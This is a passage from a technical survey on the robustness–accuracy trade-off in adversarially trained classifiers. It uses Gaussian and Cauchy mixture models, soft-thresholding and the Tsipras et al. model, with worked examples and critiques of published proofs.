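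Adversarially trained image classifiers did much worse on some classes than on others, although the classes were equally common. In the Gaussian model, lower average accuracy cannot explain this gap on its own, because one class improves. In the image classifiers, every class got worse. The Gaussian model reproduces this if it also has many weak features with means below the budget. Both classes then lose standard accuracy, and the wide class loses more.

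One step in their proof is wrong. They state that the robust classifier's intercept stays positive, which would keep the threshold on the narrower class's side of the midpoint, but in the example above the threshold crosses the midpoint. The error does not affect the result, because the proof needs only the order of the two thresholds, which is correct.

Deng and Tian describe the same effect geometrically in *Towards Understanding the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*. They state that, for two round Gaussians of different spread, the standard-optimal and robust-optimal boundaries are parallel but distinct, and they bound the distance between them. With one feature, the bounds are the two rates given above. For K = 2 and ε = 1, the bounds are 0.33 and 1.67, and the actual shift is 0.58. Under an ℓ∞ attack on d features, the upper bound grows by a factor of √d. For means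 in a random direction, the lower bound on the average distance also grows in proportion to √d when d is large.

The theorem is stated for a general ℓp attack, but the standard and robust boundaries are not always parallel. With means (2, 1), equal spreads and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the best direction turned from (2, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). Widening one class's spherical Gaussian doesn't change the best direction, so the boundary turns by the same amount when the spreads are unequal. The boundaries are parallel for an ℓ2 adversary, and for an ℓ∞ adversary when all features have means of equal size, as in the model of Xu and colleagues.

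Deng and Tian also minimise the standard error plus a weight times the robust error. In their numerical cases, with standard deviations of 3 and 6 or 2 and 18, a weight of about a quarter already brings the boundary close to the robust-optimal one. As the boundary moves, the standard error rises slowly while the robust error falls quickly. A weight of a quarter does not always have this much effect. In the example above with ε = 1, it moves the threshold only to −0.20, about a quarter of the way to the robust-optimal threshold.

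### Whether a curved boundary changes the result

With unequal spreads, a linear rule is no longer the best possible classifier. The quadratic equation for the threshold has a second solution, −6.33 in the example. To the left of it, an input is again more likely to come from the wide class, even though that class is centred on the right. The unrestricted Bayes classifier therefore predicts the narrow class only between −6.33 and −0.34. (In more dimensions, its boundary is a sphere around the narrow class.) The second threshold corrects only about four inputs in a million in this example.

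*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives conditions for the ends of such an interval under attack, for any two classes with continuous densities on a line. At each end, the inner class's density at a distance ε inside the interval must equal the outer class's density at a distance ε outside it. For ε = 1, these conditions give ends at −9.22 and 0.24. The interval for the narrow class grows at both ends, and its right end is exactly the robust-optimal threshold of the linear rule.

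The restriction to linear rules matters much more when the means are close together. Suppose both classes have mean 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 as before. The Bayes classifier predicts the narrow class between −1.36 and 1.36, and its standard error is 33.9%, compared with 41.9% for the best linear rule. Under an attack with ε = 0.5, Frank's conditions move the ends of this interval to −2.35 and 2.35. On unaltered inputs, the narrow class's error then falls from 17% to 2%, the wide class's rises from 50% to 76%, and the standard error rises to 38.9%. So the wide class can be the one that loses accuracy even when any classifier is allowed.

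Each end moves by almost twice the budget in this case. Frank observes that the robust-optimal boundary is often within ε of the Bayes boundary and proves this for some simple distributions, but concentric Gaussians are an exception. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives the optimal robust classifier for two one-dimensional Gaussians with any means and variances, again without assuming a linear rule. The method is to find the best way to pair inputs of the two classes, and for concentric Gaussians this pairing has five pieces.

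### Separating robustness from imbalance

Hu and colleagues argue that Xu and colleagues oversimplify the problem by relying on particular means and variances. The model used by Hu and colleagues assumes that both classes have the same covariance, so it excludes unequal spread.

Within that model, as their error formulas showed, turning the boundary raises the error on both classes, and only imbalance creates a disparity between them. Hu and colleagues attribute the effect of imbalance to shrinking weights. The equation for the robust-optimal w has the same form as the one for linear regression with a penalty on the dual norm of w, and a larger budget corresponds to a heavier penalty. Smaller weights reduce the input's influence relative to the prior odds. The additional disparity grows with the class ratio as long as the rare class's error stays below 50%.

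Unequal spread is a separate source of disparity, since it requires neither imbalance nor a rotation of the boundary. Hu and colleagues leave the combination of imbalance and different covariances to future work, but a short calculation shows that their effects can cancel. In the example with means −2 and 2, if the wide class is 3.125 times as common as the narrow one, the best linear threshold is −0.90 both without an attack and with ε = 1. Imbalance pushes the threshold towards the rarer, narrow class by exactly as much as the difference in spread pushes it the other way. At that budget, robustness therefore requires no loss of standard accuracy among linear rules.

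### Heavier tails than the Gaussian

Hu and colleagues also replace the Gaussians with symmetric stable distributions. This family includes the Gaussian and the Cauchy distribution. The Cauchy's tails are so heavy that it has no finite mean or variance. A weighted sum of independent stable variables is also stable, so the accuracy of a linear rule can still be computed.

When the classes have equal shares, robustness usually lowers standard accuracy here too. An exception occurs when the attack's dual norm matches the noise. For independent Cauchy features with equal scale, the noise in w·x has a scale proportional to ‖w‖₁, and an ℓ∞ attack can shift w·x by an amount also proportional to ‖w‖₁. The attack subtracts the same amount from the signal-to-noise ratio of every direction, so the best direction stays the best. The same holds for independent Gaussian features with equal scale under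 an ℓ2 attack.

Class imbalance has a different effect with Cauchy noise than with Gaussian noise. If the common class outnumbers the rare one by a large enough factor, the best standard classifier and the best robust one both always predict the common class, so the accuracy gap between the classes is 100 points with or without robust training. But if the classes are far enough apart, robust training reduces the gap by raising accuracy on the rare class and lowering it on the common class, which is the opposite of the Gaussian result.

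A one-dimensional example shows why. The centres are at −10 and 10, the scale is 1, and the common class on the left outnumbers the rare one by 4 to 1. The best threshold is 3.4. An attack with ε = 5 moves the centres to −5 and 5, and the best threshold becomes 1.7. Far from both centres, the ratio of two Cauchy densities depends almost entirely on the ratio of the distances to the centres. Halving all distances therefore roughly halves the threshold, which moves it back towards the common class. For Gaussians, halving the distance between the means doubles the threshold.

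### A middle class that disappears

With three classes, the boundary can jump as the budget grows, instead of moving smoothly as it has so far. Dobriban and colleagues study three round Gaussian classes with their means on a line and an ℓ2 adversary. A classifier needs two thresholds. It predicts the left class below the lower one, the right class above the upper one, and the middle class in the slab between them.

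If the slab is narrower than 2ε, the adversary can push every input in it out through one side or the other, so the slab yields no correct classifications under attack. The adversary can also push inputs of the outer classes into the slab, causing errors. Removing such a slab reduces the error under attack, so at the optimum the slab is either wider than 2ε or absent.

If the slab is wide enough, the robust error separates into two problems with two classes each, one for each threshold. Suppose the outer means are −L and L, the outer classes each have share π₁, and the middle class has share π₀. With unit variance and ε below L/2, the best thresholds that keep the middle class are

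c = ±[ L/2 + ln(π₀/π₁) / (L − 2ε) ]

Without the slab, the rule misclassifies every middle-class input, and classifying the rest is the two-class problem with means −L and L. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best rule of this form is always one of these two candidates, and that a single cutoff in the class shares determines which one.

In the paper's introductory illustration, the three classes have shares of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 and means of −2, 0 and 2, and the budget is 0.5. The candidates compare with the Bayes classifier as follows.

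| Classifier | Thresholds | Standard error | Robust error | Middle-class accuracy, unaltered inputs | Outer-class accuracy, unaltered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | ±0.92 | 20.5% | 39.9% | 64% | 86% |
| Best under attack with a middle class | ±0.85 | 20.6% | 39.8% | 60% | 88% |
| Best under attack | 0 | 31.6% | 34.7% | 0% | 98% |

Under attack, even the best slab correctly classifies only 27% of the middle class, which contributes about 8 percentage points to overall robust accuracy. Removing the slab loses those 8 points but gains 13 on the outer classes, whose means are 4 apart and therefore much harder to confuse. The resulting classifier never predicts the middle class, even without an attack.

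The middle class need not be rare to lose its region, although Dobriban and colleagues label this the case of a rare middle class. With these means and this budget, the optimal robust classifier gives it no region unless its share is at least about 38%, so even the largest of the three classes can lose its region. Without an attack, the Bayes classifier keeps a region for it down to a share of about 6%. The region also disappears when the error rates of the three classes are averaged, even though this averaging removes the loss of accuracy for two round classes of unequal size. The best classifier with a slab for the middle class then has an average robust error of 41.1%, compared with 37.8% without a slab.

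With shares of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, the switch happens at a budget of about 0.354. The best classifier under attack has a standard error of 20.6% at a budget of 0.35 and 31.6% at 0.36. The best robust error barely changes, because the two candidates have equal robust error at the switch. At a budget of 0.36, a defender could keep predicting the middle class and avoid the 11-point loss of standard accuracy by accepting a robust error of 33.7% instead of 33.5%. Frank similarly notes that in two-class problems, classifiers that share the lowest robust error can differ in standard error, so a careful choice among them can soften the trade-off.

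The three-class theorem compares only classifiers with two parallel thresholds, so it doesn't prove that the best classifier overall drops the middle class. The trade-off holds without that restriction, because the Bayes classifier is unique up to its boundary and its robust error is 5 points higher than that of a single-threshold rule. Frank also finds a minimum width without the restriction. For two classes with densities on a line, any robust-optimal classifier is equivalent to one in which every decision interval is longer than 2ε. Dobriban and colleagues expect similar jumps in problems with more classes, because no input can be classified robustly in a region that contains no ball of radius ε.

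## Features of unequal strength: small signals are dropped

An attack moves the best threshold when the two classes differ in size or spread. When the classes are balanced and have equal spread, the best threshold stays at zero, so robustness can lower standard accuracy only by rotating the decision boundary. An ℓ∞ adversary usually causes this rotation because a budget of ε on every feature removes a larger share of a weak signal than of a strong one.

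Let the features be independent with noise variance 1, so that Σ = I. Any other common variance would divide all the ratios below by the same number and leave the best direction unchanged. Flipping the sign of a feature gives an equivalent problem, so we can assume every mean μᵢ ≥ 0.

### The soft-thresholding rule

The attacked signal-to-noise ratio is (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂. A negative weight could only lower the numerator, so the best weights are all zero or positive. The ℓ1 norm is then simply the sum of the weights, and

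attacked ratio = [ w₁(μ₁ − ε) + … + w_d(μ_d − ε) ] / ‖w‖₂

Each unit of weight on feature i adds μᵢ to the signal and gives the adversary ε. If μᵢ is below ε, the feature costs more than it contributes, and its best weight is zero. Among the features that remain, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the ratio is highest when the weights are proportional to μᵢ − ε. The robust-optimal weights are therefore

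wᵢ = max(μᵢ − ε, 0)

and the best attacked ratio is the Euclidean length of this vector. Statisticians call the operation soft-thresholding: it shrinks every number by the same amount and sets to zero any that would change sign. The Bayes classifier, by comparison, uses wᵢ = μᵢ. The shifted-means formula gives the same answer.

Dobriban and colleagues prove that this rule is the best linear classifier for any class shares. When the shares are unequal, the weights stay the same and the threshold on w·x becomes half the log-odds of the more common class. The fixed-shift argument extends the result to all classifiers.

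They also work out the rule for three classes with means −μ, 0 and μ, among classifiers with two parallel thresholds. If the best such classifier never predicts the middle class, it shrinks the means by ε as before. If it does predict the middle class, it shrinks them by 2ε, because neighbouring classes are half as far apart and the same budget closes twice the share of the gap. A feature with a mean between ε and 2ε is therefore useful only to a classifier that ignores the middle class. So when a small change in the budget makes the best classifier stop predicting the middle class, the boundary can change direction as well as jump.

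### Why the attack adds up faster than the signal

Many weak features can make a strong classifier because their noise partly cancels. If a classifier adds up k features, each with mean m and independent noise of standard deviation 1, the total signal is km but the standard deviation of the total noise is only √k, so the signal-to-noise ratio is m√k. A hundred features with mean 0.2 give a ratio of 2, which corresponds to 97.7% accuracy, compared with 58% for each feature alone.

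The adversary's changes to the k features add up to kε instead of cancelling, so they lower the ratio by ε√k. With a budget of 0.2, the ratio falls by 2, to zero. The same adversary lowers the ratio of a single feature with mean 1.5 by only 0.2.

With equally strong features, signal and attack grow at the same rate. When weak features are added to a strong one, the attack's effect grows faster than the signal. For the Bayes classifier, the ratio without an attack is ‖μ‖₂, the ℓ2 norm of the means, and the attack reduces it by ε‖μ‖₁/‖μ‖₂. Adding a feature with a small mean m to one with a large mean a raises the unattacked ratio by about m²/2a and the reduction by about εm/a. The gain is quadratic in m and the harm is linear, so the harm is larger for small m. With a = 1.5 and m = ε = 0.2, the extra feature raises the unattacked ratio by 0.013 and the reduction by 0.025.

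These two approximations also show why the best rule shrinks the weights it keeps as well as setting others to zero. If a weak feature next to a strong one keeps its Bayes weight, it helps under attack only when its mean m is above roughly 2ε. Reducing the weight to m − ε makes the feature helpful whenever m is above ε.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Suppose one feature has mean 1.5 and a hundred others each have mean 0.2. The Bayes ratio is then √(1.5² + 100 × 0.2²) = 2.5. With a budget of 0.2, soft-thresholding leaves only the strong feature. The best-known model of the trade-off, by Tsipras and colleagues, also combines one strong feature with many weak ones.

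| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, all 101 features | 99.4% | 78.2% |
| Robust-optimal, strong feature only | 93.3% | 90.3% |

The robust-optimal classifier loses 6 points of standard accuracy and gains 12 points of robust accuracy. Without an attack, the weak features together are more informative than the strong one (a ratio of 2 versus 1.5). The defender discards the weak features because an adversary with this budget can remove all their information about the class.

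Standard accuracy falls gradually as the perturbation budget grows. The next table shows this for the robust-optimal classifier on the same data. The classifier's standard ratio is 2.5 times the cosine of the angle between its weight vector and the Bayes direction.

| Budget ε | Turn from the Bayes direction | Standard accuracy, robust-optimal | Robust accuracy, Bayes | Robust accuracy, robust-optimal |
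|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.05 | 7° | 99.3% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.10 | 18° | 99.1% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| 0.15 | 33° | 98.2% | 88.7% | 92.5% |
| 0.20 | 53° | 93.3% | 78.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.30 | 53° | 93.3% | 46.8% | 88.5% |

Most of the drop in standard accuracy occurs between budgets of 0.15 and 0.20, as the remaining weight on the weak features falls to zero. Above 0.20 the direction cannot change any further, so standard accuracy stops falling. The Bayes classifier's accuracy under attack keeps falling, and at 0.30 it is below chance.

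In general, standard accuracy never rises as the budget ε grows, and its curve has a kink wherever ε passes the mean of a feature. If one feature has the largest mean, robustness can lower standard accuracy by at most the difference between the accuracy of the Bayes classifier and that of a classifier that uses only that feature. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues plot the loss for a mixture of four correlated features and find three kinks, though kinks need not fall at the means when features are correlated.

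A defender facing a perturbation budget of 0.2 can avoid part of the loss in standard accuracy by keeping the Bayes weight on the strong feature and a quarter of the Bayes weight on each weak one. This classifier has a standard accuracy of 98.0% and a robust accuracy of 89.1%. Compared with the robust-optimal classifier, it gains 4.7 points of standard accuracy and loses 1.2 points of robust accuracy. As with the threshold in the case of unequal classes, the last step towards the robust optimum gives up the most standard accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained.

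### When robustness costs nothing

Soft-thresholding shrinks the weights of weaker features by a larger fraction, so it leaves the direction unchanged only if all the non-zero means are equal and at least ε. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that this condition, given earlier for round clouds, remains exact when the features are independent but some are noisier than others.

For correlated features, the analysis requires every feature with a non-zero Bayes weight to have a mean with the same sign as its weight. These means must all have the same magnitude, which must be at least ε. Features with a Bayes weight of zero may have means of any magnitude up to that value.

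When the condition fails, the loss of standard accuracy depends on how unequal the means are and on the budget.

### The cost of a small budget

For small budgets, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that the loss is proportional to ε² at most. They prove this for any covariance, but the formulas are easier to read for independent features with unit noise. Let S = ‖μ‖₂ be the Bayes ratio, let k be the number of features with a non-zero mean, and define

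C = k − ‖μ‖₁² / ‖μ‖₂²

C measures how unequal the means are. It is zero when all non-zero means have the same size and positive otherwise. The loss of standard accuracy then satisfies

loss ≤ Φ(−S + 2Cε²/S) − Φ(−S)

loss ≥ φ(S) · Cε² / (3S)

where φ is the standard normal density. Both bounds require ε to be at most S²/(2‖μ‖₁) and at most S/(2√C). The lower bound also requires that no mean be smaller than ε. For correlated features they prove only the upper bound.

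For a small budget ε, the drop in the standard ratio is proportional to ε² because the Bayes direction maximizes that ratio. Turning w away from this direction by a small angle θ (in radians) multiplies the ratio by cos θ, or about 1 − θ²/2, and θ is proportional to ε. Halving a small budget therefore halves θ and quarters the drop.

In the example with 101 features, C is about 27. At a budget of 0.1, the bounds put the loss between 0.06 and 0.50 percentage points, and the true value is 0.24. The conditions for the bounds hold only up to a budget of about 0.145, so the bounds do not cover 0.2. This limit matters because the loss already grows much faster than ε². Doubling the budget from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies the loss by about 7, and doubling the budget again multiplies the loss by about 25.

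Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the unavoidable loss can be negligible in practice, and that robust classifiers with near-perfect accuracy are possible in theory for small enough ε. They add that the loss shrinks exponentially as the Bayes accuracy approaches 100%. Both statements follow from the bounds, but "small enough" is a demanding requirement when there are many features. C can be nearly as large as the number of informative features, so the quantity that must be small compared with S is closer to ε√k than to ε. If the means stay the same size as the number of features grows, S also grows like √k, and a fixed ε can remain small enough. If the total signal is instead fixed and spread over more features, ε must shrink like 1/√k for the bounds to apply.

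### What the defender gets in return

The bounds apply only to the loss in standard accuracy. The gain in robustness is also of order ε² and equals that loss at leading order. The following derivation is not in the paper by Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues.

Fix the length of w at 1 and start from the Bayes direction. Turning w by a small angle θ lowers the standard ratio by about Sθ²/2. If w turns in the direction that reduces its ℓ1 norm fastest, the norm falls by about θ√C, and the attack takes ε√C·θ less. The attacked ratio therefore changes by

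ε√C·θ − Sθ²/2

This is largest at θ = ε√C/S. At that angle the turn saves Cε²/S from the attack. Half of the saving goes to pay for the lower standard ratio, and the other half is the net gain:

loss in standard ratio ≈ gain in attacked ratio ≈ Cε² / (2S)

With means (2, 1) and a budget of 0.1, the formula gives 0.00045 for both the loss in the standard ratio and the gain in the attacked ratio. The exact values are 0.00051 and 0.00048. The defender loses 0.0017 percentage points of accuracy without an attack and gains 0.0021 under one, and neither change would be visible in an experiment.

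For larger budgets there is an exact relation, as long as no non-zero mean is smaller than ε. Let R be the best attacked ratio. Expanding the formulas for the two classifiers gives

gain in attacked ratio = (R/S) × loss in standard ratio

Because R is less than S, the attacked ratio always gains less than the standard ratio loses, and the gain shrinks relative to the loss as the attack removes more of the signal. In the example with 101 features and ε = 0.2, the standard ratio falls by 1.00, from 2.5 to 1.5, while the attacked ratio rises by only 0.52, from 0.78 to 1.30.

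Robust accuracy can nevertheless rise by more than standard accuracy falls, as it did there, because the effect of a change in the ratio depends on where the ratio lies on the normal curve. The same change affects many more inputs near a ratio of 1 than near a ratio of 2, where almost every input is already on the right side. For small budgets, the gain in robust accuracy is larger than the loss in standard accuracy if S is above 1 (a Bayes accuracy above 84%), and smaller if S is below 1.

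At large budgets, a small gain in robust accuracy can come with a large loss of standard accuracy, even when the means are almost equal. Take 10,000 features with mean 0.1 and one with mean 0.11, and let ε be 0.1. The Bayes ratio is about 10, so the Bayes classifier's standard accuracy is almost 100%, but its accuracy under attack is 50.0%. The robust-optimal classifier, which minimises robust error, uses only the feature with mean 0.11. Its standard accuracy is 54.4% and its robust accuracy is 50.4%, so it loses almost 46 points of standard accuracy and gains 0.4 points of robust accuracy. C is only about 0.01 here, so the loss is tiny at small budgets, but this ε is twice the largest value for which the bounds hold.

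### Changing a few features by any amount

Defending against an adversary who can change only a few features, but each by any amount, requires a different rule. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, point out that changing one feature is enough to defeat any linear classifier. For independent features, they give a rule that is optimal in the limit of many features. It removes the features with the strongest signals, because changing one of these would help the adversary most. It then multiplies the remaining features by their Bayes weights, discards the largest and smallest products, and sums the rest.

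## One strong feature and many weak ones: the model of Tsipras and colleagues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known proof that robustness can conflict with standard accuracy. Its model resembles the example with 101 features, except that the strong feature takes only two values, so a small perturbation can't change which class it indicates. The conflict therefore depends on how much the classifier relies on the weak features.

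### The data

The classes are balanced. The strong feature x₁ equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent and normal, with variance 1 and a small mean ηy. The examples below use p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03 unless otherwise stated. With these values, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right 51.2%.

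The average of the weak features has a signal-to-noise ratio of η√d. Here η is at least 3/√d, so the ratio is at least 3 and the sign of the average gives the right class more than 99% of the time (99.87% at a ratio of exactly 3). A classifier that uses only the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only x₁.

An ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε = 2η = 0.06 can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This moves each mean from ηy to −ηy, and the averaging rule's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same budget can lower x₁ from 1 to 0.94 at most, so its sign does not change.

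Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature and the others non-robust. They distinguish the two by comparing a feature's correlation with the label, the average of yxᵢ, to the adversary's budget ε. The correlation is 2p − 1 = 0.9 for x₁ and 0.03 for each weak feature. They expect a feature to help under attack only if its correlation is at least ε, which is also the threshold at which soft-thresholding sets a weight to zero. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) calls the weak features "useful but non-robust", where "useful" means that they carry information about the class on unaltered inputs. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) had already argued that a classifier that relies on unnecessary features can be very accurate without being robust.

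### Why an accurate classifier cannot be robust

The main theorem covers every classifier, linear or not. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the adversary's budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

The proof follows a single attack, the one that subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. Without it, the weak features come from the cloud of the true class. With it, they have exactly the distribution of the other class. The classifier sees x₁ and a draw from one of the two clouds, and nothing in the input reveals whether an adversary has been at work. Two probabilities, each averaged over the two classes, describe all that matters about its behaviour:

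α = the chance that it predicts against the cloud when x₁ agrees with the cloud

β = the chance that it predicts against the cloud when x₁ disagrees with the cloud

On unaltered inputs the cloud is always the right one, so the classifier errs exactly when it predicts against it. Since x₁ agrees with the cloud with probability p,

standard error = pα + (1 − p)β

Under the attack the cloud is always the wrong one, so the classifier is right exactly when it predicts against it. With probability p, x₁ still shows the true class and therefore disagrees with the cloud. This gives

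accuracy under the attack = pβ + (1 − p)α

Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives pβ + αp²/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the product is at least the accuracy under the attack. The standard error is at most δ, so the accuracy under the attack is at most δp/(1 − p). An adversary that can also choose other attacks can only lower the accuracy further.

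With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. This is because x₁ and the weak features disagree on only 5% of unaltered inputs. To keep its standard error to 1%, the classifier can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of those disagreements. Under attack they disagree on 95% of inputs, so following x₁ in a fifth of those cases gives a robust accuracy of 19%.

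The proof doesn't depend on the training method or sample size, so more data would not help. It also doesn't require a normal distribution, only that the adversary can turn one cloud into the other. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a small example in which the adversary can reverse four of seven features. The best robust classifier uses the remaining three and, by the paper's calculation, loses 6.4 points of standard accuracy even with infinite data.

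### Classifiers between the two extremes

Tsipras and colleagues note that the bound is tight at δ = 1 − p, where the classifier that uses only x₁ has standard and robust accuracy p. A short calculation, not in their paper, shows that the bound is almost tight at higher standard accuracies too. Let z be the sum of the weak features divided by √d, so that z is normal with mean 3y and variance 1. Consider a classifier that follows the sign of x₁ unless z has the opposite sign and |z| > c. At c = 0 it uses only the weak features, and it relies more on x₁ as c grows. The table gives its accuracy without an attack and under three attack budgets.

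| Switching point c | Standard accuracy | Robust, ε = η | Robust, ε = 1.5η | Robust, ε = 2η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak features only) | 99.87% | 50.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.49 (Bayes) | 99.95% | 66.9% | 15.0% | 0.6% |
| 2.16 | 99.0% | 93.6% | 70.8% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 95.8% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 79.9% |
| None (x₁ only) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

In the last column, every row from c = 2.16 down matches the theorem's limit to the precision shown. The Bayes classifier's value is slightly below its limit of 1.0%.

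The condition that ε be at least 2η matters a great deal. With a budget of η, the adversary can already erase everything the weak features reveal about the class, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 95%. But the classifier with 99% standard accuracy still gets 93.6% under that attack, because it overrules x₁ only when z is strongly against it, and this rarely happens when the weak features are uninformative. With a budget of 2η, the adversary can reverse the weak features, which does far more harm because they then look just like real evidence for the wrong class.

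The gap between erasing and reversing the weak features widens as they become jointly stronger. With η√d = 10 instead of 3 and a budget of 1.5η, the classifier with c = 7.5 has 99.97% standard accuracy and 94.4% robust accuracy, while the one that uses only x₁ has 95% of each. The robust-optimal classifier still drops the weak features, which raises robust accuracy by 0.6 points but lowers standard accuracy by 5 points. A defender would have good reason to prefer the classifier with c = 7.5, but no such compromise exists at a budget of 2η.

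### What ordinary and adversarial training learn

A second theorem concerns training a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared length of w. Tsipras and colleagues assume that η is at least 4/√d, that p is at most 0.975, and that the penalty is tuned so that w has length 1. They prove that ordinary training on the full distribution produces a classifier with more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η. Adversarial training produces a classifier whose standard and robust accuracy are both p.

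Ordinary training gives all weak features the same weight. These features are interchangeable, so swapping two of their weights leaves the loss unchanged. Because the hinge loss is convex, averaging the original and swapped weight vectors cannot raise it, and averaging shortens w if the two weights differed. With equal weights on the weak features, the classifier's score reduces to w₁x₁ + vz with w₁² + v² = 1.

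Next, we show that v is at least 1/√2. If it were smaller, x₁ would carry more weight than z, and on the inputs where x₁ is wrong, z would too often fail to outweigh it by a safe margin. With η√d = 4, the average loss would exceed 0.016 × (1 − p). A classifier with all its weight on z has a loss below 0.0004, which is at most 0.016 × (1 − p) when p ≤ 0.975, so a smaller v can't be optimal. The constant 0.975 comes from this comparison, and the paper describes it as a convenience rather than a crucial condition.

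When v is at least 1/√2, z determines the prediction whenever |z| > |x₁|, which is almost always. The classifier is therefore accurate on unaltered inputs but almost always wrong once the adversary has reversed z. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because relying on z works better on unaltered data.

Under adversarial training the loss is the hinge loss of the worst-case margin, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. A positive weight wᵢ on a weak feature adds wᵢ(η − ε) to this margin on average, plus noise. When ε exceeds η this average is negative, and the noise can only raise the expected loss because the loss is convex. Removing the weight lowers both the loss and the regularization penalty, so training sets the weights on all the weak features to zero and leaves only x₁. The paper's appendix gives the average as 2η − ε instead of η − ε. The correct value makes the result slightly stronger, because the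 weak features drop out once ε reaches η rather than 2η.

In this model, a classifier with 95% standard and 95% robust accuracy exists, but ordinary training does not produce it, no matter how much data is used, so a defender who needs robustness has to change the training objective. The model also suggests why a perturbation designed against one classifier often fools another trained separately. All classifiers trained in the ordinary way on this distribution rely on the same weak features, so a perturbation that pushes those features towards the wrong class works against every such classifier.

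### A linear classifier for fives and sevens

To see whether the distinction between robust and non-robust features appears outside the model, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the fives and sevens in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each of the 784 pixels is a feature with a value between 0 and 1, and the adversary may change every pixel by up to 0.2. If the two digits are equally common, a pixel's correlation with the label is half the difference between its average brightness in one digit and in the other.

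The ordinarily trained classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. The adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold, as the model predicts. Some of the weakest pixels may carry no information about the class. In a finite sample, the two digits differ slightly by chance even in such pixels, and ordinary training uses these chance differences as readily as real ones.

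On the training images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. On the test images, the ordinarily trained classifier has 92.10% standard accuracy and 14.95% robust accuracy. The reported test figures for the adversarially trained classifier are 70.05% standard and 74.65% robust, which cannot both be right because robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy.

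The researchers also ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and used ordinary training on only the strongest ones. Beyond a certain point, including weaker pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, because the training method stayed the same and only the available features changed.

With few enough pixels, ordinary training gave better robustness than adversarial training on all 784. This seems to conflict with the theory, in which no choice of weights is more robust than the robust-optimal classifier. The adversarially trained classifier probably wasn't the robust-optimal one, because it learned from a limited sample and stopped after 100 passes through the data. We also shouldn't expect a sharp cutoff at exactly ε in real images, because neighbouring pixels are correlated and some vary more than others, whereas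 the model's weak features are independent and equally noisy.

### Which assumptions create the conflict

The bound is vacuous if p = 1, since x₁ alone then gives 100% accuracy with and without an attack, and there is no trade-off. By choosing p below 1, Tsipras and colleagues assume that the robust information in an input is not enough to identify its class. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. The theorem gives the severity of the conflict under this assumption, but it can't establish whether the assumption holds for images.

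Human performance is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it first appears. People recognise objects well and are not fooled by small perturbations, but Tsipras and colleagues argue in the 2019 text that there is no concrete evidence that people are both perfectly robust and perfectly accurate on standard datasets. People often make mistakes on vision benchmarks, and models outperform them on some tasks. The models may do so by using brittle features that people ignore, in which case a robust model would lose that advantage, but this explanation is a conjecture.

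The adversary must also be able to move all the weak features at once. A budget of 0.06 per feature is small next to a strong feature with values of ±1, but across 10,000 features it adds up to a Euclidean length of 6, the full distance between the centres of the two weak-feature clouds. By contrast, an ℓ2 adversary with any budget below 1 can lower the ratio of the averaging rule from 3 to no less than 2, which leaves a robust accuracy above 97.7%. With a budget of 1, it can push x₁ to zero and defeat the classifier that relies on it. Against this adversary, the supposedly non-robust features are, taken together, safer than the strong one, so whether a feature is robust depends on the adversary.

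*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) uses the same model to study an adversary who cannot change some of the features, and finds that protecting even a relatively small number of them reduces the trade-off. If a quarter of the weak features in the running example are protected, those features have a combined signal-to-noise ratio of 1.5. A classifier that uses them along with x₁ has 97.9% accuracy with or without an attack, compared with 95% for x₁ alone.

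The 2019 conference version claims more than the theorem supports. It states that there "exists an inherent tension" between robustness and standard accuracy, and it takes the model's simplicity as a sign that the phenomenon is "quite prevalent". A simple example shows that a conflict needs few ingredients, but not how often real data contain them. The abstract of the paper's final version claims only that such a tension may exist. In the paper's experiments with neural networks, standard accuracy falls as the training budget grows, but that pattern could have other causes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) also objects that the classes in many real problems lie further apart than the attacks can reach.

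## Features of unequal noise: the boundary turns

Features can differ in noise as well as in strength. With balanced classes and equal noise in every direction, an ℓ2 adversary doesn't change the best boundary. The same adversary usually turns the boundary if some directions are less noisy than others, because the Bayes classifier relies heavily on a low-noise direction even when the class means barely differ there, and a small perturbation can erase that difference.

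### The best direction under an ℓ2 attack

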